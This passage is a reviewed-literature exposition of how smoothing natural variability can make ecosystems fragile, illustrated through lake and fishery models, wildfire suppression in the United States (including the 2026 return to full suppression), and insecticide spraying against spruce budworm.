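Drawing on other research, Carpenter and colleagues also described drawbacks of smoothing that the simulations did not test. One is that managers learn less. Adaptive management, in which managers run policies as experiments, depends on seeing an ecosystem in contrasting conditions. Someone who has seen a lake at only one level of phosphorus has little idea how it behaves at another, and natural variation provides such comparisons without extra effort. Carpenter and colleagues made a similar criticism of precautionary rules that allow only what has worked in the past, because managers who follow them avoid danger without learning where it begins. This criticism has limits, since few people would want to find a reservoir's threshold by crossing it.

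Smoothing can also hide signs that a system is nearing a threshold. Near a threshold, a system typically takes longer to recover from each small push, so the effects of successive pushes build up. Its variance rises, and slow fluctuations account for more of it. In work described in an EPA grant report, Carpenter and Brock found that the variance of phosphorus in lake water changed in characteristic ways before the lake crossed a threshold.

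Carpenter (2011) reported similar results from a whole-lake experiment, in which researchers altered the food web of one lake and monitored an adjacent lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change in its food web was complete. This tested the theory in a real ecosystem, though the researchers were expecting a shift in that lake.

Evidence from marine ecosystems is more ambiguous. *Increased spatial variance accompanies reorganization of two continental shelf ecosystems* reported that spatial variance rose three years before persistent overfishing transformed the ecosystem of the Scotian Shelf, off eastern Canada. In the Gulf of Alaska, where an abrupt change in climate was the apparent cause, variance rose only one year before the ecosystem changed. The researchers could not rule out that high variance was normal in the Scotian Shelf's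 new state rather than a warning of it.

A manager who smooths a system can mask the rise in variance. Smoothing also makes the spectrum redder, which could look like an approaching threshold when there is none. Some information may survive, because steadying the total catch would not necessarily remove the differences between places that the ocean study measured. If the manager records every correction, a rising need for corrections could also show that the system is becoming harder to keep steady. But somebody has to examine those records, and Holling and Meffe argue that agencies stop looking once control appears to work.

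Carpenter and colleagues suggested that systems which rarely experience unusual conditions also become rigid. In the Goulburn–Broken catchment in Australia, irrigated farming concentrated on valuable cash crops and adapted well to ordinary fluctuations in markets and climate. The standardised system of production made the groundwater salty and brought the region close to a threshold. In Nepal, the Pumpa irrigation system became good at coping with particular fluctuations in weather and water, but vulnerable to long-term changes in the climate and in the institutions that managed the water. Neither case isolates the effect of smoothing. The Australian case in particular has another possible explanation, because irrigation can bring salt towards the surface whether or not it steadies the harvest.

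The last effect is a loss of tolerance to stress. An ecosystem copes better with a shock when its species respond differently, so that some do well while others suffer. That diversity may depend on a history of disturbance. Carpenter and colleagues wrote only that managing variance "may slow or prevent" the development of this diversity. Of the effects they described, this is the closest to Holling's original claim because the ecosystem itself changes, but they did not test it in their three models.

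### Systems tuned to known shocks

A system can also become fragile because its designers prepared it very well for the shocks they expected. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle called this highly optimized tolerance. They illustrated it with a forest on a square grid, where each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands somewhere on the grid, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield is the average density of trees left after the fire.

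When trees are planted at random, the yield rises with density only until most of the trees join into one cluster that a single spark can destroy. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle instead arranged the trees and gaps to suit a known pattern of sparks. They used firebreaks to divide the forest into small blocks where sparks were common and large blocks where they were rare. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells, this kept more than 90 per cent of the land under trees after an average fire.

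The designed forest does far better than the random one as long as the sparks follow the expected pattern. If they fall evenly across the grid instead, the large blocks are hit much more often, and larger fires become more likely than smaller ones. One tree planted by mistake in a firebreak can let a fire through to the next block. Small changes like these make almost no difference in a random forest. Carlson and Doyle noted that a designer can protect against such errors by accepting a somewhat lower yield.

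They also warned that their model was "at best remotely connected with forest management". It contains no regrowth and no smoothing from year to year, so it cannot confirm the result of Carpenter and colleagues. It shows a more general trade-off, in which good performance under familiar conditions comes with sensitivity to unfamiliar ones. In the worked example, the lake likewise becomes safer from two-year fluctuations but more exposed to ten-year ones.

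Robust control is a branch of engineering that aims to keep a system working acceptably even when the designer's picture of it is partly wrong. *How does knowledge infrastructure mobilization influence the safe operating space* (Mathias, Anderies and Janssen, 2018) cites earlier work by Anderies and colleagues that applied these methods to resource management. That work found that building robustness to some kinds of shocks involves unavoidable trade-offs. Mathias and colleagues then studied a fishery whose manager could discourage fishing by charging a fee. Because every such fishery eventually fails under random shocks of unlimited size, they defined safety as the probability of staying profitable and avoiding collapse over a fixed period.

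Even without shocks, switching the fee on and off according to the state of the fishery was safer than always charging the highest possible fee. Fishing effort responded to the fee only after a delay, and in the example with a constant fee, the stock fell to a dangerously low level on its way to recovery. When the manager had imperfect knowledge, the safe operating space could shrink enough for the fishery to collapse. In some cases the space grew, because inaccurate information happened to make the manager more cautious. Better information therefore does not guarantee a safer fishery if the manager uses it to fish closer to the safe limit.

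The same difficulty appears in a model of a real stock. Conradt and co-workers projected the future of North Sea cod under 40,000 combinations of fishing levels, emissions scenarios and assumptions about how the fish reproduce. No management strategy was robust to all the uncertainty about the model and the future climate. They recommended assessing the risks openly, including the trade-off between conserving the cod and making a profit. A manager may still choose a strategy that is fragile to some shocks, but should know which shocks those are.

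### When smoothing would be harmless

Carpenter and colleagues chose models that already contained thresholds, so their simulations show how smoothing can affect the chance of crossing one, but only field data can establish how often real ecosystems have them. In a system with a single stable state, redder fluctuations would mean longer runs of good and bad years without any permanent shift. People who depended on the system might still suffer badly, because five poor harvests in a row can ruin a farm that would have survived the same five spread over twenty years.

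Carpenter told the University of Wisconsin–Madison, "When we make complex systems too predictable, we set the stage for collapse." This claim is much broader than three simulations can support. The article is more careful, describing its results as coming from "a limited family of ecosystem models" together with other research. Results can also depend on what a model leaves out. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* describes a 2025 model that adds a link between biodiversity and how the ecosystem functions. Adding the link shrank the safe operating space, because fewer combinations of productivity and harvesting were sustainable and fewer starting conditions led to a good outcome. An agency that based its safety margin on the simpler model could make the margin too small.

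Most later work has extended the idea to other models rather than testing smoothing in the field. In *Should I stay or should I go?*, Freeman, Anderies and colleagues (2019) modelled hunter-gatherers on the Texas coastal plain who could move between two habitats that were productive in different seasons. Moving gave them a steadier supply of food and, where seasonal differences were severe enough, also supported more people. But as the population approached its maximum, the people and their resources became less able to withstand a disturbance, and a failure in one habitat could spread to the other. Freeman and colleagues called this a trade-off between reducing variance and keeping a safe operating space. Much of the danger came from the larger population, so the result is closer to Holling and Meffe's point about growing dependence than to Bode's law.

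In *Trade‐offs between temporal stability and level of forest ecosystem services provisioning*, Albrich, Rammer and colleagues (2018) used a much more detailed simulation to model a forest of about 5,700 hectares in the Austrian Alps over 200 years. They tested four management strategies under six climate and wind scenarios, and included storms and bark beetles. Higher levels of timber production, carbon cycling and soil protection were less steady over time. A greater variety of tree species mostly made these benefits steadier.

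The results of Albrich and colleagues suggest that the source of the steadiness matters, although they neither confirm nor refute those of Carpenter and colleagues because the study did not examine whether steadiness led to collapse. A mixed forest can be steady because a storm or a beetle that kills one species spares another. A manager who gets the same steadiness by correcting every deviation does not gain that protection. The variance of the timber supply might look identical in the two forests for decades, so output alone is a poor guide to a forest's safety.

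Smoothing is also less likely to do harm when a system is far from a threshold. *Universality of noise-induced resilience restoration in spatially-extended ecological systems* (2020) notes that random fluctuations readily cause a lasting shift only when a system is close to the point where its current state disappears. Further away, they may cause no shift, or may carry the system back and forth between states. A lake that receives a small fraction of its critical phosphorus load can therefore tolerate somewhat larger slow swings, but it is hard to know how much larger, particularly if the smoothing has already hidden the usual warning signs.

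Duration also matters, because a few years of support after a disaster would give slow cycles much less time to develop than the continuous smoothing that Carpenter and colleagues studied. In the models, the damage came from changing the ecosystem's own fluctuations. People can also steady what they receive without steadying the ecosystem. A fishing town could save money in good years, and a farming district could store grain or buy it from elsewhere. These buffers leave the fish and the soil to fluctuate as before, provided that the extra security does not encourage people to take more.

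Controllers can also aim at something other than a steady output. *Learning under uncertainty*, published in 2026, develops controllers that switch between strategies as they gather evidence, to keep a population or resource in existence even when managers know little about how it works. This work is so far mathematical, but it is a reasonable objection to the view that feedback itself causes the pathology. A controller that lets a population vary freely and intervenes only when its survival is at risk has little in common with the managers in the three models. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2015), where Folke is science director, likewise presented the smoothing result as a reason to reconsider how much variability is acceptable rather than as an argument against managing ecosystems.

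Some managers have reasons to smooth output even when they understand the danger. According to Carpenter and colleagues, reducing short-term variance makes output higher and more predictable at first, and the losses come later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much weight a manager gives to each period. An official who expects to leave within four years and a family that expects to fish the same waters for three generations could choose opposite policies even if they accept the same model.

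The 2020 study of spatially extended systems found that random fluctuations could restore a collapsed ecosystem if they were strong enough to tip just one part of it back into the desired state, because recovery could then spread to the rest. A manager who suppressed every fluctuation in such a system might suppress the one that would have started the recovery.

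## Fire suppression

For most of the twentieth century, the United States tried to put out every wildfire on its public land. Fire control, one of the 23 managed systems Holling reviewed, is a good test of his argument because people can measure fuel, the slow variable in a forest, and because old trees carry a record of the fires that burned before suppression.

### How fire left the forest

Before the late nineteenth century, fires often burned through the drier pine and mixed-conifer forests of the West. Lightning started many and Indigenous people started others. Most stayed on the ground, burning dead wood and killing small trees but leaving the large, thick-barked ones standing over grass. Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries*, date the end of this pattern to about 1900. Livestock had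 eaten the grass that carried the flames, colonisation had ended most Indigenous burning, and people had begun to fight fires. In the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico, the last year of widespread fire was 1899, six years before the Forest Service was founded, so its crews cannot have first stopped the fires there.

The Forest Service made firefighting central to its work soon after it was founded. In 1910, fires burned about three million acres, mostly in Idaho and Montana. In 1935, the agency adopted its "10 a.m." policy. States Newsroom's *Wildfire veterans fear federal tactics, extreme fires could put crews at risk* (2026) describes the policy's aim as suppressing every fire by the morning after it was reported. The agency dropped the policy in the 1970s, and federal managers could then let some fires burn under supervision if they threatened no homes or infrastructure, a practice known as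 managed fire. Crews still put out the great majority of fires while they were small.

### The suppression paradox and the suppression bias

Putting out fires can make later fires worse in two ways. The better-known one is the suppression paradox. When crews put out a fire, the fuel it would have burned stays in the forest. Over decades, dead wood piles up and young trees fill the gaps, until flames can climb from the ground into the treetops. The next fire is then harder to stop.

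Fire suppression immediately increases the share of burned land that burns in extreme weather, even if the forest itself does not change. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) named this effect "suppression bias" in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. It occurs because crews can usually stop a fire creeping through damp litter but can do almost nothing about one that a hot wind is driving through the treetops. Suppose lightning starts 100 fires in a summer, 95 in mild weather and five in hot wind. If crews stop the 95, nearly all the land that burns will burn in hot wind, even if the forest holds no more fuel than it did a century ago.

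The paradox is the kind of loss Holling described, because the forest itself changes. The bias is closer to the smoothing that Carpenter and colleagues modelled, because it changes the shocks rather than the forest. That smoothing made the slow swings larger, whereas the bias by itself removes mild fires without adding severe ones. Severe fires therefore make up a larger share of the fires that remain.

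The two effects are hard to separate in the field. Crews fight at least some fires almost everywhere, even in remote wilderness, and most records of their efforts cover only large fires. The data include little about the many small fires that crews stop within hours. Kreider and colleagues therefore used simulations.

### Five million simulated fires

The model generated 1,000 ignitions at a time, each with a random starting day in a 150-day season and its own sequence of wind and fuel moisture. It ran each ignition five times in identical weather and fuel, once without suppression and once under each of four policies. Three of these, called Moderate, High and Maximum, represented ordinary firefighting of increasing strength, with crews arriving after four hours, two hours and one hour respectively. Crews who arrived earlier faced a smaller fire and had a better chance of stopping it. If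 the fire escaped, they still limited its spread, but less effectively as it burned more intensely, and they had almost no effect above a certain intensity.

The researchers repeated this at 25 levels of dryness (how strongly the air dries out vegetation) and then at 25 levels of fuel (how much dead wood lies on the ground), with 40 replications at each level. Each series included five million fires and covered the equivalent of 240 years of change in dryness or fuel.

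Severity was scored from 0 for unburned ground to 3 for the greatest damage to vegetation and soil, with 2.25 or above counted as high. Under Maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was on average more than double the share without suppression. Mean severity rose by 0.21 points in the dryness series, an increase that would have taken about 102 years of continued drying of the air without suppression. The fuel series gave almost the same result, equivalent to 102 years of fuel accumulation.

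| | No suppression | Maximum suppression | Progressive suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for burned area to double as the air dries | 39 | 14 | 44 |
| Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up | 94 | 19 | 133 |
| Share burned at high severity, compared with no suppression | – | More than double | 15 to 17 per cent lower |
| Mean severity matches that of unsuppressed fires | – | About 102 years later | 14 to 17 years earlier |

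Suppression also made fires much more unequal in size. The largest 1 per cent accounted for 91 per cent of the burned area under Maximum suppression and only 4 per cent without suppression. The United States is close to the Maximum suppression result, with the largest 1 per cent of fires accounting for 98 per cent of the area burned. Crews there contain 97 to 99 per cent of fires before they reach 121 hectares (300 acres). The 4 per cent is probably too low for a real landscape without firefighters, because the model forest has uniform fuel and no rivers, bare ridges or old burns to stop a fire, so nearly every fire that gets going can become large.

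Suppression can increase the share of burned land that burns severely while reducing the total area that does. For example, suppose 100,000 hectares would burn without suppression, 20 per cent of it severely, for a severely burned area of 20,000 hectares. If suppression cuts the total to 30,000 hectares but doubles the severe share to 40 per cent, the severely burned area falls to 12,000 hectares. Kreider and colleagues acknowledged that suppression reduces the total area burned. Burned area doubles faster under suppression, but it starts from a much lower level. Suppression can only shrink a fire in their model, so the suppressed area never exceeds the unsuppressed area. The gap narrows as drier air and heavier fuel produce more fires that crews cannot stop.

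The figure of 102 years for drying assumes very high emissions. If the air dried more slowly, the same increase in severity would correspond to more years of drying. Each simulated fire is also independent of earlier ones, so the model leaves out the suppression paradox. Kreider and colleagues thought their estimate of the total effect of suppression might therefore be too low, since suppressed land accumulates fuel faster. They also left out the shortage of crews and aircraft when many large fires burn at once.

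### Fighting the fiercer fires

Kreider and colleagues called ordinary firefighting regressive because it suppresses the mildest fires most, much as a regressive tax takes a larger share from people on lower incomes. Under their fourth policy, which was progressive, crews made no initial attack, let mild fires spread and put more effort into holding back intense ones, until the fires became too intense to hold back. Fires under this policy were on average less severe than fires with no suppression, and they had the most varied effects, with a wider mix of lightly and heavily burned ground.

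A progressive policy still involves a good deal of control, much as the savanna manager did when damping only the long swings in the grass. The progressive policy's success in the model supports the golden rule more than it supports a general case against intervention.

A policy of holding back intense fires more than mild ones would be difficult to carry out. Intense fires are the most dangerous to approach, and a fire that is harmless in June may still be burning when the wind rises in August. The range of conditions in which crews can follow the policy also shrinks as the climate dries and people build more houses in places that burn. People downwind would have to put up with light smoke more often. Kreider and colleagues suggested keeping ordinary suppression near buildings, relaxing it elsewhere, and burning deliberately in mild weather. In their model, even changing from Maximum to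 Moderate suppression reduced the bias considerably.

Some firefighters have reached similar conclusions from experience. Betancourt (2026), in *America is losing its war against wildfire*, describes Dan Dallas, a Forest Service incident commander who had returned to defend some places three or four times. He decided that by keeping fires small he was only "deferring risk". In August 2023 he was sent to a group of lightning fires in the Six Rivers National Forest in northern California. Rain had fallen, and fog was settling in the canyons each morning. Dallas, the Karuk Tribe and the local forest supervisor all wanted to let the fires creep along the forest floor for as long as possible instead of bulldozing the ridges to contain them.

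It is uncertain how much later fire a policy of letting fires burn in mild years would prevent. *Using Unplanned Fires to Help Suppressing Future Large Fires in Mediterranean Forests* (Regos, Aquilué and colleagues, 2014) simulated fifty years of fire in Catalonia, assuming that in years of dangerous weather crews could stop a fire wherever it reached land burned in the previous 15 years. When the amount of burning in mild years stayed near its historical level, these old burns reduced the area burned in dangerous years by 18 to 22 per cent. The reduction reached 50 per cent only when crews left fires alone in mild years and far more land burned in those years. Regos and colleagues concluded that the policy could help but would need to be combined with other ways of reducing fuel. Firefighting is not the only cause of overgrown forests; in Catalonia, fuel had built up largely because farmers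 abandoned their land.

### The record in the trees

A ground fire often wounds a tree without killing it, and the scar in its rings shows the year of the fire. *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests* (Parks, Guiterman and colleagues, 2025) compared scars from 1,851 sites in the United States and Canada with maps of modern fires. If these sites had kept burning at their pre-1880 rate, they would have burned 4,346 times in total between 1984 and 2022. They burned 989 times, or 23 per cent of the expected number. In 2020, the worst recent fire year, 6 per cent of the sites burned, the same as in an average year before 1880. In 1748, 29 per cent burned.

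The large areas burned in recent years are therefore not historically unusual in most of these forests. But fire severity has changed in many of them, and Parks and colleagues suggested that managers pay more attention to severity and less to area. They attributed the shortage of fire to suppression, the loss of traditional burning, and the clearing and breaking up of forests. Their data do not show how much each contributed.

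The Jemez Mountains have the most detailed fire-scar record of any landscape in North America, with more than 1,200 scarred trees at 110 sites. Wion and colleagues found that between 1508 and 1899 a large fire year, in which at least a tenth of the sites burned, typically came every three years. The longest gap was 12 years. After 1899 there was no significant fire for 78 years, a period in which about 20 large fire years would have been normal. Between 1995 and 2024, a quarter of the forested landscape burned at high severity. The Las Conchas Fire of 2011 covered about 61,000 hectares, and high-severity fire has left 71 per cent of that area without trees.

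To find out whether fires this severe had occurred in earlier centuries, the researchers repeatedly placed the severely burned patches from the past thirty years at random on a map of the mountains. On average, the patches would have destroyed 38 per cent of the fire-scar sites in any thirty-year period, and no arrangement left all the sites intact. If such severe fires had been common, the trees that record the mild ones would not have survived. The test is persuasive but limited, because severe fires favour some slopes over others and researchers can take samples only where old wood remains.

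These forests may also have crossed a threshold. In the middle of a large severe burn, the nearest living conifers are too far away to supply seed, while shrubs resprout from their roots and later fires kill any young trees. Wion and colleagues describe the resulting shrubland as an alternative stable state that is unlikely to return to forest. But the climate has also become warmer and drier, and if young pines now die because the air is too dry, shrubland may be the only stable state the new climate allows, rather than one of two. In either case, the forest is gone for decades or longer. If severe fires continue at the recent rate, half of the dry-conifer forest will be left by 2055, though this extrapolation could be wrong if the remaining forest becomes harder to burn or if managers restore mild fires to it.

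Protected land, where crews tend to suppress fewer fires, is the closest thing to a comparison group. Kreider and colleagues cite studies in which fires in protected areas were less severe and more varied in their effects, as their model predicts. But land was not chosen for protection at random, and wilderness is often higher, more remote and less altered by logging and grazing than the land around it. Each of these differences could affect how it burns.

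### Where the fuel argument fits badly

The suppression paradox applies best to forests that used to burn every few years, because after several decades without fire they have missed several fires. High-elevation forests of spruce and fir may naturally go a century or more without burning and then lose most of their trees at once, so a few decades of firefighting change their fuel much less. A severe fire in these forests does not mean that management has failed. Lodgepole pine often recovers from such fires because many of its cones stay closed until heat opens them.

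The figures of Parks and colleagues vary widely by region. Sites in the north-western mountains burned 19 per cent as often as expected, those in Mediterranean California 56 per cent, and those in the taiga, the cold forest of the far north, 159 per cent. The method works only where trees survive fire, so it gives little information about shrubland.

Researchers have argued for decades about fire in chaparral, the dense shrubland that covers much of southern California. In 1983 the geographer Richard Minnich used satellite images to compare it with similar vegetation across the border in Baja California, which had much less firefighting. He found many small fires in Mexico and fewer, larger ones in the United States. He argued that suppression had replaced a patchwork of old and young shrubs with large expanses of old ones that could all burn together. His explanation is very close to Holling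 and Meffe's argument.

The ecologist Jon Keeley and his co-workers disputed this in 1999, using California's fire records since 1910. They found that fires had not become less frequent or larger over the century, even though firefighting had improved. Large fires did not depend on old fuel, because strong winds could carry them through younger shrubs too. Population growth had also increased ignitions, and suppression had roughly offset the increase. If so, the fuel argument is wrong to assume that suppression has left the chaparral short of fire.

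Keeley's records are a more direct test of whether fires in southern California changed over time. Minnich's comparison usefully includes a place with little suppression, but winds, land use and sources of ignition also differ across the border. On balance, the chaparral is a poor example of the pathology. It also shows that letting fires burn is not a safe general remedy, because shrubs that burn again before they have produced enough seed can give way to grass.

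### Drier air and protected towns

Climate explains much of the recent trend even where the fuel argument holds. *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold* cites work by Higuera and Abatzoglou, who found that differences in the drying power of the air accounted for 56 per cent of the variability in the area burned in the western United States between 1984 and 2020. Dry air does more damage where suppression has let fuel build up, so the remaining 44 per cent does not measure the effect of suppression.

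Suppression also protects people. A crew that stops a fire on the edge of a town may save hundreds of homes that summer, while the benefit of letting it burn is spread over many years and may go to someone else. But suppression can also leave fuel around towns, even in a region that has plenty of fire overall. *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities* reported that older forest surrounds about three-quarters of the communities in Canada's boreal region, with little recently burned land nearby to slow a fire.

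### Full suppression in 2026

In 2026 the federal government made full suppression its default again. The U.S. Forest Service's *Chief's 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026) places every unplanned ignition in the national forests under "a full suppression strategy". AP's *'Full suppression'* (2026) called the policy a sharp reversal of a decades-long trend towards using fire as a tool. The letter describes fire as natural and necessary and keeps prescribed burning, in which crews deliberately light fires under chosen conditions. But managed fire, the option of letting a lightning fire burn when it is beneficial, is largely gone.

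The Forest Service chief, Tom Schultz, cited 2025 as evidence of progress. The national forests had more fires that year than in any other since 2016, but the area burned was only a little over half the ten-year average. This looks like the early success described in premise 2, although the area burned in a single year depends heavily on the weather.

The 2026 season was much worse. Schneid (2026), in *The U.S. Is Having One of Its Most Active Wildfire Seasons*, reported that fires had burned more than 8.4 million acres (3.4 million hectares) across the country by 9 September. That was already about 1.3 million acres above the full-year average for the previous decade. The country had been at Preparedness Level 5, the highest level, since 18 July, and The Colorado Sun's *The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (2026) reported that some requests for help were going unanswered.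 At the start of August, a wind-driven fire destroyed more than 600 structures in and around Spokane, Washington, and forced 60,000 people to leave. Woodhouse (2026), in *In lives and homes, 2026 wildfire season exacted a high toll*, reported that twenty firefighters had been killed by mid-October.

OPB's *Fewer fires, record damage* (2026) reported that Oregon's fires that season were fewer but more destructive. The suppression bias would produce this pattern, but the state's record-low snowpack and summer lightning storms could explain the damage on their own. One summer of full suppression also could not have added much fuel to forests that had been accumulating it for a century. A proper test would compare how severely land burned in 2026 with how severely similar land burned in similar weather when managers had more freedom to let fires spread.

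State officials defended rapid attack under these conditions. Kacey KC, Oregon's state forester, told States Newsroom that the land was too dry for any fire to do good, and that every fire kept small helped. In Mountain Journal, one critic, Bill Avey, who leads an association of Forest Service retirees, called the separation of firefighting from land management a "policy failure". Critics also argued that full suppression would perpetuate the build-up of fuel and require more crews than the government has.

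The policy fits premise 5, in which managers respond to a crisis with more control, but the fifty years before it do not. In the 1970s, federal agencies recognised the drawbacks of putting out every fire and gave their managers more discretion, although the whole system had not collapsed. Lock-in was therefore weaker than Holling and Meffe suggest, though the discretion proved easy to take away.

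Suppression persists partly because managers are more likely to be blamed for letting a fire burn than for putting one out. In July 2025 the National Park Service initially chose to contain a lightning fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon rather than put it out at once. Wind then drove the Dragon Bravo Fire through the historic Grand Canyon Lodge and dozens of other buildings, and everyone could trace the damage to that decision. When crews put out a harmless fire and the unburned fuel feeds a disaster thirty years later, nobody traces the disaster back to them. Richards (2026), in *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*, reported that Brian Fennessy, who heads the new U.S. Wildland Fire Service, wants firefighters rather than land agencies to decide when a fire may burn. That would move the decision from the people who have to manage the forest afterwards to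 those who face the most immediate danger if a fire escapes.

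## Insecticide spraying and pest outbreaks

A budworm outbreak, like a forest fire, consumes growth that has built up since the last one. New Brunswick began spraying insecticide on its fir and spruce forests from the air in 1952, and the results shaped much of Holling's thinking about the pathology.

### A model of the budworm and the forest

*Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems* (Ludwig, Jones and Holling, 1978) reduced the problem to the number of budworm, the total branch area of the trees and the trees' health. Because budworm can multiply several hundredfold in a few years while trees take decades to mature, one can first work out where budworm numbers would settle in a forest of fixed size, and then let the forest grow.

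Without predators, the insects in the model follow logistic growth. They multiply at a constant rate while they are rare and level off at the number the foliage can feed. Bird predation follows Holling's earlier theory, with a limit on how much the birds can eat. The number of budworm per acre, B, then changes at the rate

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − βB²/(α² + B²)

Here r is the insects' maximum growth rate, K is the number the foliage can feed, β is the most the birds can eat in a year, and α is the budworm density at which they eat half that amount. Counting budworm in units of α, so that x = B/α, leaves only two constants, R = αr/β and Q = K/α. Apart from zero, budworm numbers hold steady where

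R(1 − x/Q) = x/(1 + x²)

The left side is the growth rate per insect, a straight line that slopes down as food runs short. The right side is each insect's risk of being eaten, which rises to a peak at x = 1 and then falls because the birds are full. The line can cross this curve once or three times.

R rises as the forest matures, because the same birds have more branches to search. Ludwig and colleagues estimated that birds could eat at most 43,200 larvae per acre per year. A mature acre has about 25,000 branches, so the birds can eat fewer than two larvae per branch, although each branch can feed more than 300. In a young stand with a tenth as many branches, the same birds could eat up to about 17 per branch. Q stays the same as the trees grow, because the food supply and α both increase in proportion to branch area.

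The field estimate of Q was about 300, but Q = 10 makes the arithmetic easier to follow. At R = 0.5 the equation becomes x³ − 10x² + 21x − 10 = 0, whose solutions are 0.68, 2 and 7.32. A population that starts below 2 settles at 0.68, and one that starts above 2 settles at 7.32.

| R (rises as the forest matures) | Low stable level | Tipping point | Outbreak level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.32 | – | – |
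| 0.40 | 0.46 | 3.69 | 5.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 2.00 | 7.32 |
| 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.40 | 7.67 |
| 0.70 | – | – | 8.30 |

Low and high caterpillar numbers are both stable when R is between about 0.38 and 0.56. As R increases from 0.40 to 0.55, the low level rises by only about half a unit, but its distance to the tipping point shrinks from 3.2 units to 0.5. This is a loss of resilience in Holling's sense, and someone who only counted caterpillars would hardly notice it. Above 0.56 the low state no longer exists, and an outbreak begins even without a warm summer or an invasion of moths.

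The outbreak ends only when R falls below 0.38, so the trees must lose about a third of the branch area they had when it began. With the more realistic Q of 300, they would have to lose nearly all of it. In the full model, an outbreak kills the trees, and the cycle starts again with a young forest.

### What spraying does in the model

Ludwig and colleagues did not include spraying in their equations, but it can be added as a constant death rate. Suppose R has reached 0.7, so that unsprayed budworm would climb to 8.3, and spraying kills them at a rate of 0.3 in the same units. The left side of the equation becomes 0.7(1 − x/10) − 0.3, and the population settles at 0.44. That is slightly below the level in an unsprayed forest at R = 0.4, so someone judging by an insect survey would think the forest was as safe as a much younger one. But if the spraying stops, the population climbs to 8.3.

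As the trees keep growing, the rate at which spraying must kill insects to hold a low population down rises from about 18 per cent of their maximum growth rate at R = 0.7 to about 39 per cent at R = 1. Control therefore becomes harder to maintain, and if it ended, the insects would have more mature trees to feed on in the outbreak that followed. Spraying lets the forest keep ageing by preventing the outbreak that would have made it young again, much as firefighting leaves fuel unburned.

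Ludwig and colleagues described a different trap that arises when spraying leaves many insects alive, as it often does. They estimated that a forest can withstand about four years of defoliation, after which budworm in an unsprayed forest destroy their own food supply. If spraying saves enough foliage to keep the trees alive, the budworm never run out of food and their numbers stay high. Ludwig and colleagues called this a "perpetual outbreak" and said it had happened in New Brunswick.

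### Forty years of spraying

New Brunswick's managers first tried to end the spruce budworm outbreak. In 1952 aircraft sprayed DDT over more than 186,000 hectares, killing up to 99 per cent of larvae in some stands. *A Conceptual Framework for the Spruce Budworm Early Intervention Strategy* (Johns, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) reports that the outbreak kept spreading and that budworm numbers soon recovered in the sprayed areas. Managers then settled for keeping trees alive until the outbreak ended, an approach called foliage protection. By 1993 they had treated 97 per cent of the province's 6.2 million hectares of forest at least once, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Q&A: Historical pesticide use in New Brunswick* (2023).

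Spraying significantly reduced defoliation, according to Gray and MacKinnon's *Historical spruce budworm defoliation records adjusted for insecticide protection in New Brunswick*, and covered nearly half of the moderately and severely infested area in many years of the last outbreak. But budworm still defoliated up to 3.6 million hectares in 1975, after more than two decades of spraying. New Brunswick treated an average of two million hectares a year from 1970 to 1983. The province certainly depended on spraying, but these figures cannot show whether spraying made the outbreak larger or longer.

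Evidence from Maine comes closer to a comparison of sprayed and unsprayed forest. *An Assessment of the Impact of Large Scale Spraying Operations* (Fleming, Shoemaker and Stedinger, 1984) analysed surveys of about 1,000 sites a year from 1975 to 1980, when the state was spraying almost 0.8 million hectares annually. A year after treatment, average defoliation was at most 20 per cent lower and the density of egg masses at most 50 per cent lower, and the reductions were often much smaller. Spraying did not substantially lower the official rating of the danger to the trees. Where there had been few budworm eggs, sprayed areas later lost more of their new foliage than unsprayed ones, but the sprayed stands in this group had been in worse condition to begin with, so spraying may not have caused the greater loss.

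### Royama's rival account

Tomoo Royama, a Canadian government entomologist, rejected the idea of two stable states. In *Population Dynamics of the Spruce Budworm Choristoneura Fumiferana* (1984), he reanalysed the field data behind it and concluded that New Brunswick's budworm numbers had risen and fallen in a cycle of about 35 years for two centuries. He attributed the cycle to parasitoids (insects whose young develop inside other insects and kill them), probably to disease, and to an unidentified cause of death that he called "the fifth agent". The two-state explanation had relied on birds and foliage, but Royama ruled out predation, food shortage and weather as causes of the basic cycle.

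The cycle depends on a delay in the response of the budworm's natural enemies. When budworm become scarce, their enemies gradually decline too, until so few are left that budworm numbers can rise again. The enemies then increase, but several years late, and eventually bring the budworm down. An outbreak therefore needs no trigger or threshold. Shared weather keeps distant populations in step. *Analysis of Spruce Bud Worm Outbreak Cycles in New Brunswick, Canada* (Royama, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2005) found that populations across the province had tended to cycle in unison since 1952.

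One of the best arguments for Royama's view is that budworm numbers rise or fall almost continuously when plotted on a logarithmic scale, which makes changes among small numbers visible. On an ordinary scale, they appear to stay flat and low for decades, as they should near a low stable state. Pureswaran, Johns and colleagues (2016), in *Paradigms in Eastern Spruce Budworm*, add that outbreaks return every 35 to 40 years, whereas forests often take more than 70 to regenerate, so forest ageing alone is unlikely to determine the time between outbreaks.

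If Royama was right, the outbreak would have happened with or without spraying, and would have ended once natural enemies had multiplied enough to bring the pest's numbers down. Spraying could still have wasted money or saved timber, but it would not have caused an outbreak that began when spraying stopped, so the case would no longer illustrate Holling and Meffe's mechanism.

Outbreaks are also far older than spraying. Tree rings from old timbers record at least eight outbreak cycles since 1700 and three probable outbreaks between 1577 and 1700, and budworm droppings in peat go back 6,800 years. Insecticides therefore did not create the outbreaks, and Holling never claimed they did. If his argument is right, outbreaks should become longer or worse after decades of suppression. Some tree-ring studies found that outbreaks grew larger and more severe in the twentieth century. Critics replied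 that rings can miss mild outbreaks, and logging, which changed the mix of trees, could also explain an increase.

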